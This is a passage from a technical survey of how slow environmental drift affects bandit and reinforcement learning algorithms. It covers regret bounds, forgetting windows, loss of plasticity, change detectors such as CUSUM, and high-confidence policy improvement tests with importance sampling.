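A learner that picks the arm with the highest estimate loses at most about twice this error per step, since it can only confuse arms whose true means are within that distance of each other. It must also divide its observations among the arms, which raises the loss by a factor of $K^{1/3}$. With a constant step size $\alpha$, the estimate lags by $\delta/\alpha$ and has noise of about $\sqrt{\alpha/2}$, so the best step size is of order $\delta^{2/3}$ and the error is again of order $\delta^{1/3}$.

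This supports the view that slow change is harmless, as long as the learner forgets at the right rate. At $\delta = 0.000001$, an arm's mean can move across the whole range of rewards in a million steps, yet the learner's error stays near 0.01 throughout.

### A learner that never forgets

If a learner weights all past data equally and a mean drifts steadily in one direction by $\delta$ per step, the learner's error after $t$ steps is about $\delta t/2$ and keeps growing for as long as the drift lasts. At $\delta = 0.000001$, the error is only 0.005 after 10,000 steps, so a trial of that length would not reveal the problem. After a million steps it is 0.5, half the range of rewards.

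In the long run, slower drift does not help a learner that weights all past rewards equally, because its error is half the total drift at any speed. Suppose arm A's expected reward is always 0.6, while arm B's starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.000001 per step. B overtakes A at step 200,000. Even if the learner could see both arms' rewards at every step, its average for B would not reach 0.6 until step 400,000, when B's expected reward is 0.8. It would lose a total reward of 20,000 because of the delay. If it averaged only the last 10,000 steps, its average for B would reach 0.6 about 5,000 steps late, and it would lose about 12, ignoring the effects of noise. If B improved a thousand times more slowly, the learner with equal weights would choose the wrong arm for 200 million steps instead of 200,000, and lose 20 million.

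Ornik and Topcu compared equal weighting with their drift-aware method, which uses a known limit on how fast each probability can change. In one simulation, a robot could move north, south, east or west on a five-by-five grid. Over 100 steps, the north and south actions gradually swapped effects, as did the east and west actions. Averaged over time, the error in the estimated probabilities was 0.11 for equal weighting and 0.03 for the drift-aware method. The two did about equally well at first, but by step 120 the drift-aware estimates were exact, while the equal-weighting estimates were still recovering from outdated data. When the robot had to visit the four walls in a fixed order, it made 38 visits by step 200 with the drift-aware method and 18 with equal weighting.

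The drift-aware method also did better when the environment changed twice as fast as the method's assumed limit, with a mean error of 0.06 against 0.12. In another simulation, where the probabilities rose and fell periodically, the mean error was 0.28 with equal weighting, 0.14 with a sliding window and 0.06 with the drift-aware method. Ornik and Topcu suggest a memory of one divided by the drift limit, which is about 200 steps here. For a plain average, the trade-off above suggests a window closer to 34 steps, so a shorter window might have narrowed the gap. The change in these simulations is also fairly fast, since the robot's actions reverse completely within 100 steps. The results confirm that a learner makes larger errors when it weights old data as heavily as new, but not that this happens at the speeds people usually call slow.

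### Why no learner can do much better

A sliding window is a crude method, and a more sophisticated one might seem likely to lose much less. Besbes and colleagues proved that in the worst case it cannot. For every learning method, some environment within the variation budget causes a dynamic regret of at least

$$C\,(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the environment drifts at a steady rate, so that $V = \delta T$, this is again of order $\delta^{1/3}$ per step. The proof constructs the difficult environment as follows:

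1. Divide the run into blocks of $B$ steps. In each block, one randomly chosen arm has a mean of $1/2 + g$ and all others have a mean of $1/2$.
2. Set the gap $g$ to about $1/\sqrt{B}$. This is also roughly the precision of an estimate from $B$ observations, so the learner cannot reliably find the good arm before the block ends. It loses about $\sqrt{B}$ in each block.
3. Draw the next block's good arm independently, so that nothing the learner has found out is of any further use. The $T/B$ blocks then cost it about $T/\sqrt{B}$ in total.
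4. Make the blocks as short as the budget allows. Each new draw uses up $g$ of the budget, so $gT/B$ must not exceed $V$. This gives blocks of about $(T/V)^{2/3}$ steps and a regret of about $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives a compact version for any number of arms $K$, with blocks of $B = K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$ steps and a gap of $\sqrt{K/B}$. Ignoring the factors of $K$, a run of a million steps with a budget of 1 has 100 blocks of 10,000 steps and a gap of 0.01. The regret is of order 10,000, compared with about 1,000 in the hardest unchanging environments.

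But the means in this construction jump by 0.01 between blocks rather than drifting slowly, so the lower bound leaves open whether a learner does better when the change at every step is small. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Suk, 2024) cites two earlier papers that together answer this. Slivkins (2014) achieved regret of order $\delta^{1/3}T$ with a method that knows the drift rate, and Krishnamurthy and Gopalan (2021) proved that no method can improve on this order of regret for slow drift in general. Replacing each jump in the construction with a ramp shows why. If the good arm's mean rises by 0.01 over 5,000 steps and then falls back, the drift rate is only 0.000002 per step, but the learner still has too little time to find the good arm.

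Besbes and colleagues also showed that a learner can come close to the lower bound by running a standard bandit algorithm and restarting it from scratch at fixed intervals of about $(T/V)^{2/3}$ steps. They simulated this method on two arms with a variation budget of 3, which they either spread over the whole run or used up in the first third. In both cases, the regret grew roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so using up the budget three times as fast hardly affected how the regret grew with the length of the run. When they let the budget grow with the square root of $T$, the regret grew as $T^{0.92}$, somewhat faster than the $T^{0.83}$ that the theory predicts for long runs.

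### Why the regret never levels off

For a fixed drift rate, a regret of $\delta^{1/3}T$ grows in proportion to the length of the run. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, note that under continuous gradual change, regret can grow more slowly than the length of the run only if the environment eventually settles down. In a fixed environment, the learner can explore until it finds the best arm and then keep using it, but in a drifting one its knowledge keeps going out of date, so it has to keep exploring and incurring regret.

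Many published rates look better because they assume slower drift in longer runs. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Komiyama, Fouché and Honda, 2021) lists a regret of about $T^{1-d/3}$ for methods designed for gradual change and $T$ for ordinary methods. The better rate follows from $\delta^{1/3}T$ if the drift rate $\delta$ falls as $T^{-d}$. With a fixed drift rate, both kinds of method have linear regret, but a learner that forgets at the right speed may lose 0.01 per step, while one that never forgets may lose 0.5. The smaller loss may be acceptable in a shop's recommendation system.

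### When slow drift costs less

The worst case needs rewards that keep changing direction. If the drift is smooth as well as slow, the learner loses less. Suk measures smoothness with an exponent $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the gap between an arm and the best arm can only change at a limited speed. At $\beta = 2$, the speed itself can only change gradually too, so the gap cannot turn round sharply. Leaving out other factors, the lowest possible regret is of order

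$$T^{(\beta+1)/(2\beta+1)}$$

For a million steps, this is 10,000 at $\beta = 1$, about 4,000 at $\beta = 2$, and, when $\beta$ is very large, close to 1,000, as in a fixed environment.

The ramps in the previous example explain the improvement. To mislead the learner, another arm must become slightly better for a while and then slightly worse. If the arm's mean reward has to speed up and slow down gently, it takes longer to rise by a given amount. Fewer of these reversals then fit into the run, and the learner has more time to find the good arm during each one. Suk proves that an existing algorithm achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, without needing the smoothness of the changes as an input.

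How much reward a learner loses to drift also depends on whether the drift changes which action is best. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, simulated two arms whose rewards shared a rapid common fluctuation, on top of slower fluctuations of their own. In an example run of 1,000 steps, both rewards were extremely volatile, but the best arm changed only five times. Varying the speed of the common fluctuation barely affected the regret of the algorithms they tested, while varying the speed of the separate fluctuations did affect it. They prove that the regret per step depends on how unpredictably the best action changes, however much the rewards themselves move.

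*A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) similarly gives a method whose regret is of order $\sqrt{KT(S+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of times the best arm changes. The method does not need to know $S$. In the earlier example, B overtakes A only once, so over 500,000 steps this formula gives about 1,400, while $\delta^{1/3}T$ gives 5,000. Slow drift in a single direction, such as wear on a motor, often changes the best action only a few times, if at all, and a learner designed for change can then follow it with little regret.

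### Larger problems and unknown drift rates

In an MDP with several states, the learner's actions also determine what it can observe next. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first general bound of this kind for MDPs. Their method restarts on a schedule, and with high probability its regret is at most of order

$$(V^r + V^p)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}\, D\,S\,\sqrt{A}$$

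up to logarithmic factors. Here $V^r$ and $V^p$ are the total variation in rewards and in transition probabilities, $S$ is now the number of states, and $A$ is the number of actions. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the quickest route. It must be finite, which rules out the permanent slip into a bad state from the earlier example. A learner can follow drift in this sense only where it can recover from its mistakes.

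The bound's growth with $T$ and $V$ is the best possible, but its constants are large. For an MDP with ten states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and a total variation of 1, the full bound at 95% confidence only falls below $T$ after about $3 \times 10^{15}$ steps. Until then it guarantees nothing, since a learner with rewards between 0 and 1 cannot lose more than $T$. The theorem shows how the loss grows but gives little information about its size in a problem of practical length.

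The method of Ortner and colleagues requires knowing the total variation in advance, just as choosing the right window length requires knowing the drift rate. If a learner uses the 10,000-step window suited to $\delta = 0.000001$ but the true drift rate is ten times as high, its error is about 0.1, while a shorter window could have kept it near 0.02. A very short window would guard against faster drift, but its estimates would be noisy even when nothing changes.

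In *Hedging the Drift*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) avoid this guess by using a second bandit algorithm to choose the window. They divide the run into stretches, and the second algorithm treats each possible window length as an arm and learns which yields the most reward. They report a regret of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3} + T^{3/4}$. For a million steps and a budget of 1, the extra $T^{3/4}$ term is about 32,000, compared with 10,000 for the term due to drift.

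Their main setting is the linear bandit, in which an arm's reward is a weighted sum of its features and the weights drift. *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (2021) found an error in the published analyses of this setting, including that of Cheung and colleagues. The corrected regret bound is of order $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, except in special cases such as the ordinary bandit with separate arms. The guaranteed loss per step is proportional to $\delta^{1/4}$, so making the drift 1,000 times slower reduces it by a factor of less than 6.

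MASTER, published by Wei and Luo in 2021, also needs no advance knowledge. It runs several copies of a learning algorithm on different timescales and restarts when its tests detect a change. Its regret bound grows at the best possible rate, but Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated that the bound is too loose to be informative for any run of up to $4 \times 10^{14}$ steps.

Preparing for drift also loses reward if the environment is stationary. According to Komiyama and colleagues, nearly all bandit methods for changing environments deliberately keep trying every arm, which loses about $\sqrt{T}$ in reward over $T$ steps. A good stationary method loses only about $\log T$ divided by the gap between the best two arms. For a million steps and a gap of 0.1, these losses are about 1,000 and 140. Someone confident that drift will stay negligible for the whole run therefore has a reason to keep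 the stationarity assumption. Komiyama and colleagues avoid the extra loss with a window that grows until the data appear to have changed, but they can guarantee this only if all the arms change together.

### The computation behind each update

Regret measures lost reward but not computing time. In an MDP, even a small, known change can require a lot of computation, because the value of a state depends on the states that can follow it. If one reward changes at the end of a corridor of 1,000 states, the values of all the states leading to it may change too, and an agent must then revise all of them to keep its values exact.

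Peng and Papadimitriou (2024) studied how much computation such updates take in the worst case. Gerogiannis and colleagues summarise the result as showing that restarting the learning process often takes no more computation than continuous adaptation, and sometimes takes less. A small change in the rules therefore does not guarantee that the update will take little computation. However, an agent under slow drift can often postpone the update. If the bounds on a small change show that the old values are still accurate enough, the agent can wait until several changes have accumulated and process them together.

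### Neural networks that stop learning

A well-chosen window of data helps only if the learner can still learn from it. Neural networks sometimes lose this ability after long training on a sequence of different tasks, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. If slow drift had the same effect, a deep reinforcement learning agent might keep up with the environment for months and then fall further and further behind.

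Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether the speed of change matters. In one experiment, a small network had to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, with new random labels for each task. When the tasks changed abruptly, its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. Liu and Mou then inserted intermediate tasks that changed the old labels into the new ones step by step. Two large steps per change helped somewhat. With 50 small steps, the network kept nearly perfect accuracy, apart from a minor decline after about 35 tasks.

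They found a similar pattern when a language model had to learn a series of ciphers and the training data shifted gradually from one cipher to the next. The benefit was smaller for images with rearranged pixels, because abrupt changes reduced accuracy on new images by only about 10% over 100 tasks.

Liu and Mou explain the results by how networks learn. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, much like walking downhill in a landscape. An abrupt change of task replaces the landscape and can leave the network stuck in a valley where its error is still high. A gradual change moves the valley a little at a time, so the network can follow the bottom as it moves. Their theorem assumes that training reaches the new bottom before the next small change begins, so it assumes a fast learner, as the two-timescale argument does.

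These experiments support the belief that slow change does less harm than abrupt change, but they all involve supervised learning, in which the network receives the correct answers. A reinforcement learning agent changes its own training data whenever it changes its policy, so its data can shift abruptly even when the environment drifts slowly. The method of changing the labels may also have made the task easier. Halfway through each change, every image had the same uniform mixture of labels, which gave the network a chance to unlearn the old labels before learning the new ones. There is no such neutral period when a motor wears out or a patient becomes more sensitive to insulin.

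## Why slow drift is hard to detect

If a policy no longer learns, nothing corrects it for drift until somebody notices that the environment has changed. The usual safeguard is a change detector. When the drift is slow, the detector's alarm may come too late, depending largely on whether the harm comes from how far the environment has moved or from the losses that add up before anyone reacts.

### False alarms and delay

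A detector can raise a false alarm or respond late to a real change. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard detector that E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write the version for upward shifts as

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest reading, such as the error of a prediction, $\nu$ is the average reading under normal conditions, and $k$ is a small allowance called the slack. At each step, the procedure does the following:

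1. It subtracts the normal average and the slack from the new reading.
2. It adds the result to the running sum $g$.
3. If the sum is negative, it resets the sum to zero.
4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

Suppose the usual mean is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the slack is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. Readings of 0.3, 1.4, −0.2 and 0.8 then give sums of 0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. While nothing changes, each reading lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, so the sum keeps returning to 0. If the mean jumps to 1, the sum grows by an average of 0.5 per step and triggers the alarm after about 10 steps.

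With these settings, false alarms occur about once every 930 steps. Raising the threshold to 12 reduces that to about once every million steps, while the delay in detecting a jump to 1 grows only from 10 steps to about 24. For a sudden change of this size, an engineer can therefore avoid nearly all false alarms with little extra delay.

Slow drift is harder for this detector to catch. If the mean rises by 0.0001 per step, it takes 5,000 steps to reach the slack of 0.5. Until then, the sum still tends to fall back to zero, which erases the accumulated evidence. A slack of 0.05 would work much better for this drift, but to choose it the engineer would have to know roughly the drift rate in advance.

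### How long a drift stays hidden

A rough calculation shows how long even a well-informed detector needs. Suppose the detector is given the normal mean and the time at which a drift would have started, its direction and its speed. To test whether the drift is real, it calculates how many times more probable the data are if the mean has been rising by $\eta$ per step than if it has stayed constant. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the evidence for drift, and the detector raises an alarm when the evidence reaches a threshold $h$. With $h = 5$, the data must be about 150 times more probable under drift.

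If the mean has moved by $m$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, one reading adds $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the evidence on average. After $t$ steps of drift, $m$ is $\eta t$, so the average evidence after $n$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{(\eta t)^2}{2\sigma^2} \approx \frac{\eta^2 n^3}{6\sigma^2}$$

Setting this equal to $h$ gives the approximate delay:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{6\sigma^2 h}{\eta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

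If the reward at each step falls by as much as the mean has moved, the total loss before the alarm is about $\eta n^2/2$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $h = 5$, the results are as follows:

| Drift per step $\eta$ | Delay in steps | Shift at the alarm | Total loss before the alarm | Total loss if the run ends at 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67 | 0.67 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.0001 | 1,440 | 0.14 | 104 | 104 |
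| 0.00001 | 6,690 | 0.07 | 224 | 224 |
| 0.000001 | 31,000 | 0.03 | 483 | 50 |

Slower drift does less harm at any one moment but more in total before the alarm, because it goes undetected for longer. If the drift is 100 times slower, the environment has moved about a fifth as far when the alarm comes, but the total loss by then is nearly five times as large.

In a run of limited length, the total loss rises and then falls as the drift gets slower. Over 10,000 steps, the loss peaks at about 274, when the drift is about 0.0000055 per step and the alarm comes just as the run ends. Slower drift usually goes undetected, but the run is too short for it to cause much loss.

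A monitor therefore warns of slow drift in time if harm begins only when the environment has moved past some limit. The shift at the alarm is about $(6\sigma^2 h \eta)^{1/3}$, which shrinks as the drift slows, so a slow enough drift triggers the alarm before the environment reaches any given limit. For a limit of 0.1, the drift rate must be below about 0.000033.

Insulin dosing is a problem of this kind. In the earlier example, with a drift of 0.1 per day and a typical error of 10 in each day's estimate, the ideal detector would raise the alarm after about 67 days, when the effect of a unit has risen from 50 to 56.7. The unchanged policy then lowers a reading of 220 to 107 instead of 120, which is harmless. If the drift were ten times slower, the alarm would take about 311 days, but the reading would fall only to 114. For a shop that loses a little revenue on every recommendation, however,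 the total loss is what matters.

Detection is slow because the signal is weak, so small sudden changes also take a long time to detect. By the same reasoning, a sudden shift of 1 takes about 10 steps to detect and reduces total reward by 10, while a sudden shift of 0.1 takes 1,000 steps and reduces it by 100.

### How far the calculation can be trusted

The formula describes an ideal detector, but the delays of more realistic ones grow in the same way. One such detector fits a straight line to the readings and tests whether its slope differs from zero. The variance of the fitted slope is about $12\sigma^2/n^3$, which again makes the delay proportional to $\eta^{-2/3}$. This test does not require knowing the normal average in advance, and it takes about 59% longer than the ideal detector to collect the same evidence. A CUSUM with the best slack for the speed of the drift takes only about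 4% longer than the ideal detector. With a threshold of 5, it raises a false alarm roughly once in a period 20 times as long as its delay.

The exponent is the same as for the learner's best data window because both require enough steps for the accumulated drift to stand out from the noise left after averaging.

The formula gives a typical delay, but individual alarms can come much earlier or later, because when the average evidence is 5, its standard deviation is about 3.2. The formula also assumes that each reading adds new information. Successive rewards in reinforcement learning are often correlated, and if only one reading in ten adds anything new, the delay roughly doubles. Raising the threshold $h$ from 5 to 12 lengthens the delay by only about a third.

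The assumption about losses matters more, because it can change the conclusion. If the policy was the best one before the drift and performance declines smoothly around that point, a small shift may cause a loss proportional to its square. For a loss of $m^2$ per step, the total before the alarm is about $2\sigma^2 h$, which is 10 at every speed in the table. Slower drift then does no more harm before the alarm than faster drift, which supports the belief that slow change is harmless. But this holds only if the detector monitors the drifting quantity itself. If it monitors only the reward, the change it must detect is also proportional to the square of the shift, and slower drift again causes a larger total loss.

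### A reference that moves with the drift

All these delays assume that the detector has a fixed picture of normal conditions. Without one, it can miss a steady drift indefinitely.

Suppose that every evening a program estimates the average effect of a unit of insulin over the last seven days and compares it with the average over the seven days before. With a drift of 0.1 per day, the true difference between the two averages is 0.7, but the typical error in the estimated difference is 5.3. The program raises an alarm only when the estimated difference exceeds three times this error, or about 16. By day 300 the unchanged policy has become dangerous, but the true difference between the two weeks is still 0.7. The program raises an alarm on about 0.2% of evenings, compared with 0.13% if nothing were drifting.

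Longer windows help, because the difference between their averages grows with window length while the noise shrinks. With this drift, each window would have to cover about 57 days for the average difference to reach the alarm threshold. If the drift were ten times slower, each would have to cover about 262 days. Windows of any chosen length will miss a drift that is slow enough, no matter how long it lasts.

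The remedy is to always compare the latest week with the first one. The difference then grows by 0.1 every day and reaches 16 after about 160 days. By then a unit lowers glucose by 66, and a reading of 220 falls to 88, which is lower than intended but not yet dangerous. Testing for a slope takes only about 106 days at the evidence threshold of 5, because it also uses all the data from the weeks in between.

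A fixed reference has disadvantages too, because it raises alarms about seasonal changes that will reverse and about legitimate changes such as a new type of insulin. Somebody has to decide when to replace the reference, and if the clinic does so on a routine schedule, it recreates the original problem. Even the ideal detector, if reset every 30 days, would collect less than a tenth of the evidence it needs before each reset.

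In *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, Lee and Shim (2025) built a drift detector for reinforcement learning that compares an agent's routes with a fixed reference, the ideal route. A simulated agent followed a fixed policy through a small maze 1,000 times, sometimes slipping sideways. They scored its routes against the ideal one using measures designed for comparing strings of text, such as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. They then altered the transition probabilities at random, by four different amounts, and tested whether the scores had changed.

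Lee and Shim's measures raised no false alarms when they compared two sets of routes from the unchanged maze. Most of the ten measures also detected every alteration, but three missed the smallest. Larger alterations did not always produce larger changes in the scores. The average number of edits was 2.65 in the original maze, 2.19 after the second-smallest alteration and 2.73 after the largest. A drift through these stages could therefore bring the average back close to its original value, although the alterations were random and a different set might have given different results. Lee and Shim changed the maze in single steps, so they did not measure how long a gradual drift would stay hidden.

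### Testing a whole record for stationarity

A team with a log of past data can also test whether the environment was stationary throughout it. The test by Li and colleagues asks whether the optimal values $Q^*$, the best achievable return from each action in each state, stayed the same. It has four steps:

1. For each candidate moment of change, estimate $Q^*$ separately from the data before and after that moment.
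2. Measure the difference between the two estimates, giving less weight to moments near either end of the record, where one of the estimates rests on little data.
3. Take the largest weighted difference over all candidate moments.
4. Simulate how large this number would be by chance if nothing had changed, and reject stationarity if the actual number is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

Because the test compares long stretches of the record, it avoids the problem of two short windows that move together. Li and colleagues tried it on simulated records of 25 or 100 subjects with 100 decision times each. Some changes were sudden and others smooth. The test kept the false alarm rate under control in every setting, but it missed smooth changes more often than sudden ones.

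A gradual change is probably harder to detect than a sudden one of the same size because it creates a smaller difference between the earlier and later averages. If a quantity jumps by 1 in the middle of the record, its average is 1 higher in the second half than in the first. If it instead climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the whole record, the two averages differ by only 0.5. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the test needs about four times as many subjects to detect the steady climb as reliably. Li and colleagues prove that the test detects a real change given enough data, but their theorem assumes a single sudden change.

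Late or imperfect detection can still help. In a further simulation, Li and colleagues ran the test after every 25 decision times and trained the policy only on data since the last detected change. When the changes had strong effects, this policy earned much more reward than one trained on all the data, and about as much as one trained with knowledge of when the changes actually occurred.

### Alarms that restart a learner

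Some learning algorithms contain a change detector and restart when it signals a change. MASTER, which needs no advance knowledge of the drift, uses two such tests. One checks whether average rewards are higher than the algorithm's optimistic estimates allow, and the other checks whether they fall too far below those estimates.

Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that these tests cannot work in runs of practical length. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can ever find a difference greater than 1. The threshold for the test for high rewards, in a run of $T$ steps, is at least

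$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln T}{\sqrt{T}}$$

For a million steps the threshold is about 15.6, so even the largest possible change would not trigger an alarm. The threshold falls to 1 only at about 1.24 billion steps, which Gerogiannis and colleagues give as the minimum run length for the tests to work. Their formula for the other test has 18 in place of 54, so its threshold reaches 1 at about 80 million steps.

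Neither length is realistic for most applications. Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum length at 143 billion steps for a two-armed bandit with MASTER's originally proposed settings.

The tests would also miss a sudden jump from the worst possible reward to the best, so the speed of the change does not cause this failure. In shorter runs, MASTER restarts at random times. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an error later found in MASTER's regret analysis invalidates the published proof of its guarantees.

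Their own method, DAL, combines an ordinary bandit algorithm with a change detector. At intervals it also takes a fixed set of actions that the algorithm might otherwise skip, because a change in an action's rewards cannot be detected if the action is never taken. One of the detectors they use, the generalised likelihood ratio test, splits the record at every possible point and measures the evidence that the two parts have different means. When the detector raises an alarm, DAL clears the record and restarts the bandit algorithm.

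This detector suits slow drift because it keeps the whole record since the last restart and does not require the drift's speed as an input. By the approximation used above, it takes about 4% longer than the ideal detector to detect the drift if the record includes a long period before the drift began, and about 75% longer if the drift and the record began at the same time.

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues compared DAL with WeightUCB, which gives recent observations more weight, in three kinds of bandit problem whose parameters took a small random step each round. They gave only WeightUCB the true amount of variation in each run. At the smallest step sizes, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times DAL's in one problem and 3.4 times in another. WeightUCB did better than DAL in two of the three problems once the steps were large enough, and stayed 3–4% behind in the third.

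These results support the belief that slow change does little harm to a learner. A slowly drifting environment looks much like a stationary one over the learner's recent observations, and DAL can wait until the accumulated shift is large enough to detect. But a random walk often reverses direction, so it moves away from its starting point much more slowly than a steady drift with steps of the same size. DAL also did well in a separate experiment with steady drift over 50,000 steps, though only at one speed. The guarantee on DAL's detection delay assumes sudden changes.

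Sudden changes can also go unnoticed if the detector gets little data. In one experiment with runs of 50,000 steps, a detector that used only the observations from the extra actions caught an average of 5.1 of 9.3 sudden changes, with a mean delay of 1,624 steps. When DAL favoured the actions that had so far shown the most evidence of change, the detector caught 6.3 and the mean delay fell to 1,030 steps.

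### Gradual drift in a simulated spacecraft

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on a policy trained to land a simulated spacecraft. They fitted each detector to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps, then introduced nine kinds of fault, each in 20 further runs and always starting at step 166. In the gradual-drift condition, the spacecraft's movements per step grew steadily larger over 200 steps and then stayed at the new level. A sudden version of the same fault applied the full effect at once.

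Mittag and colleagues measured how well a detector separates faulty from normal conditions by the probability that its score is higher at a faulty step than at the same step of a normal run. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Sudden fault | Gradual fault |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, best detector | 0.927 | 0.869 |
| Normal steps wrongly flagged when the same detector catches 95% of faulty ones | 17% | 49% |
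| Average delay of the alarm, same detector | 297 steps | 326 steps |
| Average delay of the alarm, fastest detector | 27 steps | 81 steps |

Gradual drift was harder to detect on every measure. The comparison is not exact, because the paper does not report the final strength of the gradual fault, which is set in a configuration file. Even if both faults ended at the same strength, the gradual one would average only 70% of that strength over the 334 steps after it began. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the gradual fault's lower average strength rather than its slower onset.

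Stronger faults are easier to detect. When Mittag and colleagues varied the strength of the sudden fault, the best detector's separation rose from 0.608 for the weakest version to 0.927 for the strongest. A gradual fault passes through the weak levels first, and at those levels even this detector does little better than chance.

The detector with the best separation predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses its prediction error as the score. Its alarm came so late because Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at its highest score on normal validation data. This made false alarms rare, but the average delay under gradual drift was close to 334 steps, the value they recorded when no alarm came. The fastest detector, which tracks statistics such as averages and slopes over a moving window, separated gradual drift from normal conditions less well, at 0.799.

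CUSUM, which adds up deviations from a constant average, did poorly, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to suit gradual drift. Its average separation over all nine faults was 0.495, no better than chance, and they give no separate figure for gradual drift. Its scores also tended to rise during normal runs. A spacecraft's speed and position change throughout a landing even when the rules stay fixed, so CUSUM can falsely signal drift during an ordinary landing.

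A later alarm does not always mean more damage. If both faults had the same final strength and the fastest detector always took its average time to raise an alarm, the spacecraft would have experienced the equivalent of 27 steps at full strength before the alarm for the sudden fault, but only about 16 for the gradual one. In the earlier calculation, slower drift did more damage before the alarm because the delay grew fast enough to outweigh the smaller shift. Here the delay only tripled, and the gradual fault had reached only about 40% of its final strength by then.

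## How a safety test that assumes stationarity approves a worse policy

A change detector raises an alarm only after the environment has changed, and by then a bad policy may already be in use. A safety test runs earlier, before a proposed policy replaces the reference policy. But if the test assumes stationarity, slow drift can cause it to approve a policy that is already worse than the reference policy.

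### Proposing a policy and testing it

The test that Chandak and colleagues examined in 2020 comes from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The user chooses a minimum performance and a tolerated chance of error $\alpha$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It sets aside a fifth of the recorded episodes for training and keeps the rest for the test.
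2. It searches the training episodes for one candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test.
3. From the test episodes, it computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If the method's assumptions hold, the true performance is below this bound with a probability of at most $\alpha$.
4. If the bound reaches the minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the reference policy stays in use.

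The split matters because a search compares many policies. If two bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%, and it grows with every further policy. The 5% limit on error also applies to each test separately. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's limit for repeated tests. Over ten rounds at 5% each, the chance of at least one error can reach 50%, even in a stationary environment.

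In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the minimum to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a similar test for self-driving cars, in which the candidate's lower bound must exceed the current policy's estimated performance on the same data. Chandak and colleagues use a stricter rule that also allows for uncertainty about the reference policy. They deploy the candidate only if its lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the reference policy's performance. Each bound has an $\alpha/2$ chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most $\alpha$.

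In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to other kinds of machine learning and other kinds of harm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the solution that the algorithm returns, and $g$ is a measure of undesirable behaviour that the user chooses. In one of their examples, $g$ is the increase in low blood sugar when a new insulin policy replaces the initial one. Over 200 simulated trials, their algorithm never made low blood sugar more common, and it could find a better policy from one to five months of data. A similar algorithm without the safety constraint often made low blood sugar more common.

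### Estimating how a new policy would have done

A spam filter is easy to test on old data because the emails are the same whichever filter is used, but an insulin policy is harder to test because a different dose would have led to different glucose readings. *Advanced Topics*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial on Seldonian algorithms, gives this as the reason reinforcement learning needs off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's performance from data that another policy produced.

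The usual method is importance sampling. It multiplies each recorded return by a weight that is high if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to take the recorded actions:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose that a policy makes one choice per day, between a low and a high dose. The reference policy chooses the low dose 80% of the time, and the new policy would choose the high dose 80% of the time. Ten days of records might look like this:

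| Dose | Days | Return each day | Weight | Sum of weighted returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 0.5 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 1.0 |
| High | 2 | 0.7 | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 5.6 |

The weighted returns add up to 6.6, so the estimate for the new policy is 0.66 per day. This equals its true performance, since $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.66$. The reference policy's average is 0.54.

The estimate is right on average but can vary widely, because two of the ten days supply most of the total. It would have been 0.93 if the reference policy had happened to choose the high dose on three days, and 0.39 if it had done so on only one. The weights also multiply over an episode, so with ten such choices per day they would range from about a millionth to about a million. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) criticises importance sampling for its high variance and its failure on long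 tasks.

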